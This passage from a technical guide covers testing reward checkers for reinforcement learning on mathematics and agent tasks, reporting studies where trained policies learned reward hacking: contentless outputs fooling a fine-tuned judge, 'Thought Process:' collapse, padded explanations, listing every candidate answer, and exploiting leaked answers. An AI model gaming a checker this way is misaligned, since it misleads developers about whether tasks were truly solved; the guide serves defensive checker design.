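Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected responses from several models, and used GPT-4o to label each response correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers used the GPT-4o labels to measure the precision and recall of three rule-based checkers. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that are accepted, or 1 minus the false-negative rate.

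On responses from a strong reasoning model, precision was about 99% or higher for every checker and dataset. Recall was between 92% and 95% on the MATH problems and between 78% and 88% on the harder Skywork-OR1 set. On a separate set of general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%, so the worst checker rejected nearly two thirds of the correct answers. Recognising some of the missed answers as correct required mathematical knowledge. For instance, one checker did not treat 45° and π/4 as the same angle.

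Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules fail to match. An audit on a weak starting model's responses may therefore overestimate the checker's recall, and false negatives may become more common as the policy improves during training.

Xu and colleagues looked only at rejected responses. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed a widely used rule-based checker. Two language models then reviewed these responses, and 38.5% were judged correct by both. The researchers read 200 of this group themselves and found only one mistake.

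The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, not a false-negative rate, although Xu and colleagues' abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The full run produced about a million responses. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all the responses outside the rejected group, it rejected about 87,000 of some 860,000 correct responses, or roughly 10%. This rough estimate is close to the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker on MATH-500. The share among rejections matters too, because it means that more than a third of the model's apparent failures were correct answers.

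The most common cause was differences in ordinary language, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came second and notation third, as when one answer gives an interval and the other an inequality. Xin's rewrites mainly exposed problems with punctuation, but Xin tested other checkers and applied changes by rule instead of having a model choose them. Rewriting answers is an easy way to find bugs, and a sample of real responses shows which bugs will lead to the most lost reward.

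### How rejection steers the policy

False negatives do the most damage on hard prompts, where correct responses are rare. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 difficult problems and had language models re-examine the checker's verdicts. On average, about 20% of responses were correct but rejected. Early in training, 50% of prompts had no response that the checker accepted, but only 35% had none that the language models judged correct. So on 15% of prompts, the policy solved the problem at least once but learned nothing because the checker rejected every response.

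The result is worse if the checker also accepts a response it should reject. Suppose two of eight responses to the tank problem give the right answer as "2.1 × 10^4", which the checker rejects, and a third lists several candidate answers, which the checker accepts. If that is the only response accepted, it alone gets a positive advantage, and training makes the two correct solutions less likely.

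Usually the policy adapts by changing how it writes. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject a common formatting mark, the models first stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to box their answers because Math-Verify rejected unboxed ones. This does little harm if the developer wants the accepted format anyway. But it makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because the early gains may come from learning the format rather than the task.

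A strict checker may also make hacking more attractive by lowering the reward for honest work. Wu and Tang's limit on correct responses had that effect, but they did not test a checker that wrongly rejects answers.

### Repairs and what they cost

Better normalisation is the easiest repair. Removing a closing full stop or a line break takes a line or two of code and adds almost nothing to training time. But each new rule can make the checker accept wrong answers. A rule that deletes every full stop turns 2.1 into 21, and one that deletes every comma turns the pair "3,5" into 35. The developer should rerun both the distractors and the paraphrases after every change.

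Another option is to train only on problems with simple answers, but the model may then do worse on questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 250 such questions. A model trained on an easy-to-check dataset scored 53.0% on it, while the same model trained on harder-to-check problems with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 58.6%. The two training sets differed in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

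When rules cannot cover the variety of answers, the developer can have a language model judge only the responses that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. It raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 for another, and added about 6% to training time. A version that reasoned before judging performed about as well, but training took 54 hours, compared with 19 for the simpler version.

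Almost all of the first policy's gain came from the hard-to-check benchmark, where its score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, its average gain was only 0.2 points, while the second policy's gain was about 1.6 points. The rule-based checker also graded those three, so it may have missed some correct answers there.

Huang and colleagues tried a similar combination with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had no special training as a judge. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer.

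A combined checker accepts a response if either part accepts it. Adding the judge can therefore only lower the false-negative rate and can only raise the false-positive rate. In Huang and colleagues' measurements on one dataset, recall rose from 93.5% to 96.8% while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. The overall precision includes the easy answers that the rules had already accepted. Of the responses that the rules rejected and the judge accepted, only about 70% were correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for their judge, so readers cannot weigh the correct answers it recovered against the wrong ones it accepted.

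### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned their judge on about 20,000 of its own judgements, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. On responses that the rules had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

The trained judge was a worse source of reward than the untrained one. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce certain responses that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Its best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for rules alone and 57.3 with the untrained judge.

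The same thing happened with other data. With the Skywork-OR1 problems, the fine-tuned judge led to a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On science questions, the policy ended at 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. A different judge of the same size, also trained for the job, beat the rules on both datasets, with 60.6 on the mathematics and 45.0% on the science. The untrained judge had survived a training run, but it still accepted many of the deliberately empty or manipulative answers that Huang and colleagues gave it. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find these flaws. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but not always.

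Discriminative judges, which return a verdict directly, resisted best. A generative judge writes out its reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading response can steer this reasoning towards the wrong verdict. They tested the idea by training a policy with a rule-based checker backed by a discriminative judge. Throughout training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, with no collapse.

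However, such judges may be stricter than general-purpose models. Li and colleagues found that four of them recognised only 54% to 65% of correct responses to mathematics questions, while a general-purpose model recognised 92%. The general-purpose model was slightly less accurate overall because it accepted more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi found that one discriminative judge classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it to supply the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

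Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules have both high precision and high recall. Elsewhere, they recommend adding a judge, preferably a discriminative one, to recheck the answers that the rules reject. A developer who adds a judge has to run the distractor tests on the rules and judge together, because the judge can accept wrong answers that the rules correctly rejected.

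## Testing with wrong answers

The second test gives the checker distractors and counts how many it accepts. Different kinds of distractor test different parts of the checker, so a thousand of one kind can miss a fault that a single answer of another kind would expose. For the tank problem, whose answer is 21,000 litres, a small set might look like this:

| Kind | Response | Fault that would let it through |
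|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 21,001 | a tolerance that is too wide |
| Typical mistake | 12,600 (the amount lost) | a wrong reference answer |
| Number copied from the prompt | 33,600 | a comparison with the whole worked solution, which also contains 33,600 |
| Right number, wrong final answer | "21,000 remain at first, so the answer is 12,600" | extraction of the first number |
| Several answers at once | "33,600, 12,600, 21,000 or 8,400" | a search for the reference anywhere in the response |
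| Empty or format only | no text, or an empty answer box | a missing answer that counts as a pass |
| Sampled from the policy | whatever wrong answers the model gives | faults that nobody thought of |

### Building the set

Each distractor needs a matching correct answer, in the same form, that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects both the wrong "Final answer: 12,600 litres" and the correct "Final answer: 21,000 litres", it may be unable to handle the unit. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) follows this rule with τ-bench, a benchmark that gives software agents customer-service tasks such as refund requests. A recorded successful run scored 1 when replayed unchanged. The same run scored 0 when one database entry was changed in meaning but not in form, and a run with a wrong answer in the right form also scored 0. Since the unchanged run passed, the errors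 must explain the zeros.

A short program can produce near misses. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes creating wrong training labels by adding or subtracting a number within 10, flipping the sign, or altering the numerator and denominator of a fraction. The output needs a check, because some of these changes leave the value the same. For example, adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator turns 1/2 into 2/4, and flipping the sign of 0 leaves 0.

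A checker can accept a wrong answer that is far from the correct value. Suppose that, to treat 50% and 0.5 as equal, a checker accepts any answer that matches the reference, 100 times the reference or a hundredth of it. On the tank problem, where the correct answer is 21,000 litres, it will also accept 2,100,000 litres and 210 litres.

Typical mistakes take more thought, because someone has to work through the problem and see where a solver could go wrong. Nusrat (2026) did this in *MedPhysBench* for ten kinds of medical physics calculation, such as the settings for a radiotherapy beam. The benchmark generates problems with fresh numbers and includes 97 named mistakes, each written as a function that returns the wrong answer for those numbers. For a family of tank problems, one function would return the amount lost and another would subtract it twice, so every new problem would come with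 its own wrong answers.

Nusrat wrote the list of mistakes before running any model, and a strong model turned out to make at least one of them regularly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a standard correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations that needed it. In one published example, the omission changes the result by 3.0%. The benchmark's grader allows a 1% error in that example, so it rejects the answer. A checker with a 5% tolerance would accept it, and could repeatedly reward a policy that makes the same mistake.

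To test whether the checker rewards copying, the developer should submit each number in the prompt as an answer, and also submit the whole prompt as a response. Egashira and colleagues' policy learned to repeat its prompt, so training can produce such responses. If a copied number happens to be the correct answer, it can't be used as a wrong answer in the test, but the correct answer may be too easy to guess from the prompt.

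### Why 21,001 passes

The three-stage checker in Xin's audit accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

When a whole-number answer is too high by one, the left side is 1, so for a positive reference r, the checker accepts the answer exactly when r ≥ 10,000. The tank's reference is 21,000, so 21,001 passes.

Xin tested four checkers on 1,287 reference answers, giving them a wrong answer that was off by one each time. One checker rejected all 1,081 wrong answers where the reference was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every wrong answer.

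Overall, the checker accepted 206 of 1,287 answers, or 16.0%. This is the share of large references in the sample, because the checker always makes this error on prompts with large references and never on the others. A dataset of city populations might give a rate near 100%, and a dataset of exercises with two-digit answers would give 0%. Neither the overall rate nor the confidence interval that Xin reports, 14.1% to 18.1%, gives the chance of an error on a particular prompt, because the checker's result for a given answer, such as 21,001, is already certain.

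Off-by-one answers also make the rule look stricter than it is when the reference is small. If the reference is 21, the checker rejects 22 but accepts 21.002. A better test submits one answer just inside the checker's tolerance and one just outside it, such as 21,002 and 21,003 for the tank.

The flaw matters most on problems where the typical mistake is being off by one. For example, there are 21,001 whole numbers from 10,000 to 31,000, inclusive. A model that subtracts without adding one will answer 21,000, and this checker will reward that answer.

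The fix is to choose a tolerance for each prompt. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, allows an error of 50 on a count of 1,374,915 cells, enough to cover small differences in how analysts filter the data. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would allow an error of 137. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of factual questions, replaced a general instruction about rounding with an accepted range in each reference answer. For some very large quantities, such as national budgets, it accepts answers within about 5%. The tank problem needs no tolerance, because its answer is an exact whole number.

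*SpatialBench* also supports one-sided limits, which pass any answer at or above a set value. An absurdly large number, such as a trillion, is a good distractor for such a checker.

### The right number in the wrong place

The response "21,000 remain at first, so the answer is 12,600" tests whether the checker reads the right part of a response. The contract should specify which part counts as the final answer and how to grade a response that gives several. Nusrat's grader reads the last answer box and fails any response that gives a range or a list of alternatives there. This works when a problem has one answer.

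Checkers differ in how they handle correct answers with several parts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares three mathematical checkers on responses that spread a correct answer over separate boxes. Two checkers accepted an answer of four pairs of numbers with each pair in its own box, and one rejected it. Only one checker accepted an answer of ten whole numbers split between two boxes. Accepting such answers is reasonable, but a checker that combines boxes should also be tested with a distractor that boxes every correct part and adds one more box with a wrong value. If the checker accepts this distractor, the policy can raise its chances of reward by boxing every candidate answer.

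The same trick works outside mathematics. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some τ-bench tasks require only that the response contain a short string such as "4", so an agent can pass them by returning all the data it has.

Arunkumar and colleagues used tests of this kind in the audit that helped them predict how training would fail. Their models had to explain an access-control program's decisions by citing the features of each request that caused it to be allowed or blocked. Another program could compute those features exactly. Before training, the researchers tested several flawed checkers on explanations they knew to be faithful, incomplete, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong about the decision.

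One of the checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so this checker could not detect padding. Because it returned a graded score rather than a 1 or a 0, Arunkumar and colleagues measured its errors by comparing explanations in pairs. It scored the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of pairs, with each tie counted as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this checker for 150 steps. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features although only three mattered.

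A bad result on the pairs doesn't always lead to this kind of hacking. A checker that looked only at the decision preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. But nearly every response stated the right decision and so earned full reward, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

### Empty responses and samples from the policy

An empty response should fail, but some checkers pass it. *Establishing Best Practices* reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks. In some of these tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse. An agent that ignores the customer leaves the database in the same state. *The Double Measurement Confound* also reports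 that an empty run satisfied 5 of 115 retail tasks.

Faulty scoring code can have the same effect. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring code gave it a perfect score. The remedy is to run the validity check first and give no reward to submissions that fail it.

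For the tank problem, the developer would submit an empty response, an empty box and the words "Final answer:" with nothing after them. If a language model acts as judge, the developer should also submit a lone colon and stock openings such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

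The developer should also collect wrong answers from the policy itself, since these include mistakes that nobody would think to invent. But a checker may reject all of them and still accept other wrong answers. Cai and colleagues examined 500 responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH-500 problems. A rule-based checker wrongly accepted none of them, while a language model acting as judge wrongly accepted 168.

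The samples were therefore enough to reveal the judge's flaws. The rule-based checker had zero false positives, but this shows only that it accepted none of this model's ordinary mistakes. The model had not been trained against the checker, and might learn to fool it during training. Constructed distractors cover responses that the model does not yet write, such as a list of every candidate answer.

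### Planted bugs in three kinds of checker

Ray tested the whole approach on checkers with known bugs. For each of three tasks, Ray wrote a buggy checker and a strict one and gave both the same responses. The tasks were simple arithmetic, small Python functions, and tool calls in JSON, a structured text format that a model can use to make a program send an email or schedule an event. A response that the buggy checker accepts and the strict one rejects reveals something to repair.

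The buggy arithmetic checker accepted the first number in a response, wherever it appeared. The buggy tool-call checker looked only for the required fields and ignored the tool's name and the field values. The buggy code checker ran a few visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected output. Over ten runs with different samples of test cases, the average false-positive rates were 0.832 for arithmetic, 0.869 for tool calls and 0.557 for code. The strict checkers accepted no wrong responses.

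Ray then repaired the buggy checkers one step at a time. The table gives the number of wrong responses accepted at the start and after each repair.

| Task | At the start | After each repair, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | require a marked final answer: 28; reject contradictory final answers: 28; tighten the tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | check the tool's name: 374; check the values: 187; reject extra fields: 124; reject duplicate fields: 62; allow no text around the call: 0 |
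| Code | 55 of 100 | ignore printed output: 26; add hidden tests: 0; check the function's name: 0; add a time limit: 0 |

The order of the repairs affects how useful each one looks. Rejecting contradictory answers removed nothing in arithmetic, but it came after the rule about marked answers, which may already have caught the cases it would have removed. A developer who skips the steps that showed no gain could therefore leave a differently built checker accepting wrong answers.

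Since Ray planted the bugs and wrote the test cases to trigger them, the high rates are weak evidence of how often real checkers fail. They also depend on the mix of cases. The strict checkers' rates of zero are hard to interpret for tool calls and code, because those test sets contained no correct responses. The arithmetic set had 80 correct responses in each run. In a smaller study of 4 correct and 16 wrong programs, the strict code checker accepted the 4 correct ones and rejected the rest, while the buggy checker accepted all 20.

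Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct arithmetic responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the right value appears in a sentence but is never marked as the final answer. "The tank still has 21,000 litres in it" would be an example. Ray calls this a mismatch between contracts, not a bug, because Math-Verify's contract does not require a marked answer. If the training prompt requires one, the developer has to add that rule.

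Another checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify, so it may have rejected some wrong responses only because it couldn't parse them. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls that Ray gave it, but it could not parse any of them.

In the last experiments, Ray tested whether a search guided only by reward would find the bugs. He used two simple methods that choose among fixed response templates. One keeps and modifies the templates that score well, and the other adjusts a separate weight for each template. On arithmetic, both earned an average reward of about 0.97 from the buggy checker, but the strict checker accepted only 15% to 17% of their responses. When the methods trained on the strict checker, reward and correctness matched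 perfectly, which was inevitable because the strict checker supplied both numbers.

In another test, a search found a response that fooled the buggy checker within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four tries in every trial. These numbers mostly reflect how many of the templates were traps. About 87% of the tool-call test cases fooled the buggy checker, and if the same was true of the templates, two random picks would succeed about 98% of the time. The templates and search methods are simple stand-ins for a language model in training, and Ray doesn't claim that they predict how quickly a real policy would find a bug. The test does show that reward alone can lead a search to a bug when many of the available responses are wrong but rewarded.

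### Making sure that a distractor is wrong

A distractor that happens to be correct makes a good checker look faulty. If 16% of the distractors were correct, a perfect checker would accept that 16%, and a developer who tightened the rules in response would introduce false negatives.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a published dataset that earlier researchers had built to study training on wrong labels. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that those researchers had classed as incorrect. Zhu and Kang picked 20 at random and found that 8 were correct. Some of the problems had several valid answers but only one in the reference. In other cases, the software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

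They cleaned the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers it could find for each problem.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that Math-Verify had missed because of differences in form.
4. The researchers read 100 random cases, added any errors to GPT-5's instructions and repeated the process with a new sample.

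The final sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. It deliberately risks removing good labels to avoid keeping bad ones. If GPT-5 Pro adds a wrong answer to its list of correct ones, the dataset only loses a usable wrong label. Distractors are easy to replace, so the developer can likewise discard any doubtful one.

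Some correct labels may still have remained. If 16.4% of the labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time.

The mistake had changed the outcome of an experiment. The earlier researchers had reported that a model trained only on wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels on MATH-500. With the cleaned labels, Zhu and Kang found a gap of 9%. The model also earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from correct ones, because it was repeating its own mistakes. Mistakes sampled from the policy are therefore especially important distractors, since a checker that accepts one rewards the policy for an error it already makes.

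Sampled answers are also the hardest to label. The developer can't use the checker under test to label them, because it would label any wrong answer it accepts as correct. The distractors would then all be answers it rejects, so it would appear to have no false positives. Many of those distractors would also be correct answers, as Xu and colleagues found when they reviewed a checker's rejections. The labels have to come from a person, a stronger model or a separate calculation.

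Distractors made by altering the reference answer are easier to trust. Xin calls the acceptance of such a distractor a certified false positive, because the alteration is designed to change the answer's meaning, so nobody has to judge whether the result is wrong. This works only if the reference is correct and is the only correct answer. If a problem asks for any prime factor of 21,000 and the reference is 5, subtracting 2 gives 3 and adding 2 gives 7, which are both also correct.

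Checking answers with a second calculation helps, but it can repeat a mistake in the problem's specification. Nusrat compared two separate implementations of the *MedPhysBench* solutions on 60,000 generated problems, and they agreed almost perfectly. But both followed the same written specification, which departed from a published radiation-protection standard. The four best models had only nine answers marked wrong in total. Five contained real errors, while the other four followed the standard where the benchmark's problems had misstated it or left a point open.

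## Testing whether the reward can be had without solving the task

A checker can pass both of the earlier tests and still reward a model that hasn't solved the problem. Suppose the tank prompt asks only whether more than 20,000 litres remain. The checker accepts "yes", "Yes." and "yes, it does", and rejects "no" and an empty response. It grades every answer correctly, but a model that skips the arithmetic and guesses "yes" or "no" at random earns the reward half the time.

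Better matching rules can't fix a question that lets a model reach an accepted answer without doing the work. The developer has to test for this weakness, usually by running a model on the prompt as well as running the checker.

### How often right answers come from shortcuts

Shortcuts seem to be common on hard problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether frontier models' solutions replaced the essential step with guessing, numerical search or a remembered answer that merely fitted the question. The rate of such shortcuts was 2.2% on ordinary mathematics problems, 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Problems with short, easily checked answers, the kind RLVR favours, were especially prone to shortcuts.

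These rates are rough. Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds because the judges found only 61% of the shortcuts in 300 solutions labelled by experts. But the published figures imply that the experts disagreed with about a third of the shortcuts the judges flagged, so the true rates could be lower or higher than reported.

It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut, either. One of the problems gives a 32-digit number, the product of six consecutive primes, and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes nearby until six of them gave the right product. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the answer is right, and many developers would accept the method. Before testing for shortcuts, a developer should decide whether a prompt has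 to teach a particular method or only produce correct answers.

### Guessing without written reasoning

The best-known test for guessable prompts comes from the Kimi Team's report *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The team noticed that some complex problems have simple answers, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. They first excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. A proof question already states its conclusion, so a final-answer checker has nothing to check. For general question-answering tasks, they then asked a model to guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and removed the prompt if any of eight guesses was right.

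If each guess is right with probability p, the chance of removing the prompt is

1 − (1 − p)^8

because the prompt survives only if all eight guesses are wrong. The same formula with 64 in place of 8 gives the chance that a policy that only guesses earns at least one reward in a group of 64 responses, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*.

| Chance that one guess is right | At least one right in 8 (prompt removed) | At least one right in 64 |
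|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |
| 12.5% | 65.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

The test almost always catches questions with two possible answers and usually catches those with four. If a model can guess the answer to a prompt one time in twenty, the test misses that prompt about two times in three. In training with large groups, guesses on such a prompt would still earn rewards in nearly every group. The developer would need 45 guesses to have a 90% chance of removing it, and 230 if the model could guess the answer only 1% of the time.

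The Kimi Team report that filtering with eight guesses removes most easy-to-hack prompts, but they don't say how they counted those that remained. They also don't compare training with and without the filter, so its benefit to the trained model is unknown.

In the formula, p is the probability that this particular model guesses this particular answer, which can be far from one divided by the number of possible answers. If the model nearly always guesses "yes", p is close to zero on every yes/no question whose answer is "no". Those prompts would not be filtered out, even though a policy that learned to say "no" could collect the reward on all of them. This is a good reason to exclude whole question types before any model starts guessing.

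### Honest prompts that the test removes

A model that answers correctly without writing anything down may have solved the problem rather than guessed. The tank problem takes two short steps, which a strong model can probably do without writing. The guessing test would then remove the prompt, even though the correct answer is a five-digit number that is very hard to guess.

If the policy itself can do this, removing the prompt loses little, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt it always solves. The loss is larger when the guessing model is much stronger than the policy, since the policy might have learned from the prompt. The loss also grows with the number of guesses. If a model can solve a harder problem without writing out its reasoning one time in ten, allowing eight guesses will remove that problem 57% of the time.

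*SUREON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about surgical videos, uses a less drastic rule. It gives several language models the question and the answer options without the video, asks each model repeatedly, and scores each by the share of tries it gets right, so a single lucky guess doesn't rule out a question. If a developer removed prompts only when at least four of eight guesses were right, the problem that the model solves one time in ten without writing out its reasoning would almost always survive, since its chance of removal would fall from 57% to 0.5%. But a yes/no question answered by coin toss would survive 36% of the time. The softer rule therefore suits a dataset that no longer contains questions with very few possible answers.

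Another advantage of *SUREON*'s test is that it withholds something the solver needs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, describes doing the same for web-search tasks. The team dropped questions that a model could answer without its search tools, because the model had probably memorised the answers. For the tank problem, the developer could delete the figure of 33,600 litres and ask again. The model could no longer work out the answer in its head, so if it still answered 21,000, it must have remembered the problem or found the answer elsewhere in the prompt. The developer could then remove prompts that give the answer away and keep those that are merely easy.

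### Dropping or converting multiple-choice questions

Many later projects screen for guessable questions. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filtered its mathematics problems by guessability, verifiability and difficulty. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025), which turns programming exercises into reasoning questions, dropped any question with eight or fewer possible answers. It also had a 72-billion-parameter model vote on whether each question was easy to guess. *Ring-lite* (2025) removed all multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions.

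To find these questions in a large dataset, *Big-Math* (2025) searched the text for lettered or numbered options in order, and searched the answer and the last line of the solution for "true", "false", "yes" or "no". It then used a language model as a second check for multiple-choice questions, because a text search can miss some option formats. To test the filter, the team read 100 flagged questions and 100 unflagged ones.

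A developer can remove the options from multiple-choice questions and ask for the answer directly, instead of discarding the questions. *UloRL* (2025) did this for general reasoning data and *FEVO* (2025) for financial questions, and both give guessing as the reason. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is largest?", are meaningless without their options, and a model used to rewrite them may change what they ask. Open answers are also harder to match than letters. A checker that only had to recognise "B" now has to treat "vitamin B1" and "thiamine" as the same answer, so the developer has to repeat the paraphrase tests.

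### Making wrong options harder to eliminate

Keeping the multiple-choice format can work if the wrong options are good enough. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, begin with a simple model of how flawed reasoning leads to the right option:

chance of the right option = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of pure guessing. The remaining term, s, measures how strongly the model favours the right option despite its flawed reasoning, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. Take λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. With four options, the chance is 42.5%, and increasing the number to ten lowers it only to 35%. If better wrong options reduce s to 0.2, the chance falls to 22.5% with just four options. (These values only illustrate the formula.)

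For the tank problem, the options 21,000, 50,000, 33,600 and 3 would be easy to narrow down, because a tank that loses water can't end up with more than it started with, and 3 litres is absurd. The options 21,000, 12,600, 8,400 and 25,200 are harder to narrow down, because the wrong ones come from plausible mistakes.

Guo and colleagues tested this on questions they had cut down to two options, the right one and one wrong one. They defined the strength of a wrong option by how often a model chose it when the model got the question wrong. The table shows accuracy on ten-option test questions after training.

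| Wrong option used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest for that model | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Choosing the strongest wrong option gained less than one point over choosing at random, while choosing the weakest lost 3 to 7 points. Avoiding weak options therefore matters much more than finding the strongest one. With weak options, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every attempt and wrote less reasoning.

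The number of options mattered mainly when it differed between training and testing, and the mismatch hurt performance more when the training questions had fewer options. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model adapts to the number of options it sees in training. Accuracy on a familiar format is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the subject.

They then improved existing questions by having a language model propose new wrong options. Each new option replaces the weakest existing one if the policy picks it more often. Seven rounds on about 10,000 medical questions took an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. After training on the improved questions, average accuracy on five medical tests was 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the original questions gave 40.9% and 49.5%, and the best of three conversion methods gave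 40.9% and 50.9%.

Those gains are modest, and four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favours training in that format. The fifth asks for short answers, and Llama did slightly better on it after training on converted questions.

The improved options reduced undeserved rewards but didn't eliminate them. In a sample of 200 responses, the share that reached the right option through flawed reasoning fell from 26% to 11%. Like distractors, the new options can turn out to be correct. In a check of 5,000 questions, 222 had at least one proposed option equivalent to the right answer, and a separate equivalence test caught these cases.

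### Cutting the reasoning short

A policy may also write long, plausible reasoning that has nothing to do with how it got the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by cutting off the model's written reasoning at several points, forcing it to answer immediately each time, and recording the average reward. A model that needs its reasoning should earn little until near the end, while one that already has the answer earns the reward almost from the start.

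Suppose the developer cuts the reasoning on the tank problem at five points and gets these average rewards:

| Share of reasoning kept | Model that calculates | Model that copies a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The area under each curve, which Wang and colleagues call the TRACE score, summarises the result. It is about 0.38 for the model that calculates and 0.98 for the one that copies (again, invented numbers). The first row, where the model keeps none of its reasoning, is essentially the Kimi Team's guessing test.

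To evaluate the method, Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts or checkers with planted loopholes. In one setup, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to do the mathematics normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. Wang and colleagues flagged a response if its score exceeded the same model's average score before training.

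The method worked much better than reading the reasoning. With the disguised answers, it reached an F1 of nearly 1 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off around 0.7. On programming tasks with a leaked solution, the method scored about 0.6 and reading the reasoning scored below 0.1. All the loopholes were artificial, and real ones may be less obvious.

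The test works best with a short pilot run because it compares a trained model with the same model before training. It can also show which part of a dataset is at fault. When only about a quarter of the prompts contained the disguised answer, Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The language model identified the problem numbers as the difference without being told what to look for.

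A high score can also have causes other than cheating. A strong model may be able to answer an easy problem before it writes anything, or may keep writing long after it has solved the problem. Wang and colleagues also found that models relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they were guessing among the possible answers. If the untrained model already exploits a leak, its baseline will be high and the comparison will miss later cheating. Finally, using the score as a penalty in training might teach a policy to delay its answer, which Wang and colleagues expect but didn't test.

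Models can learn to exploit a leak even when it is harder to use. In a further experiment, the leaked answer was replaced with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The more steps the calculation took, the longer the models needed to learn to use it, but they reached almost full reward in every version.

### Renaming the objects in a logic task

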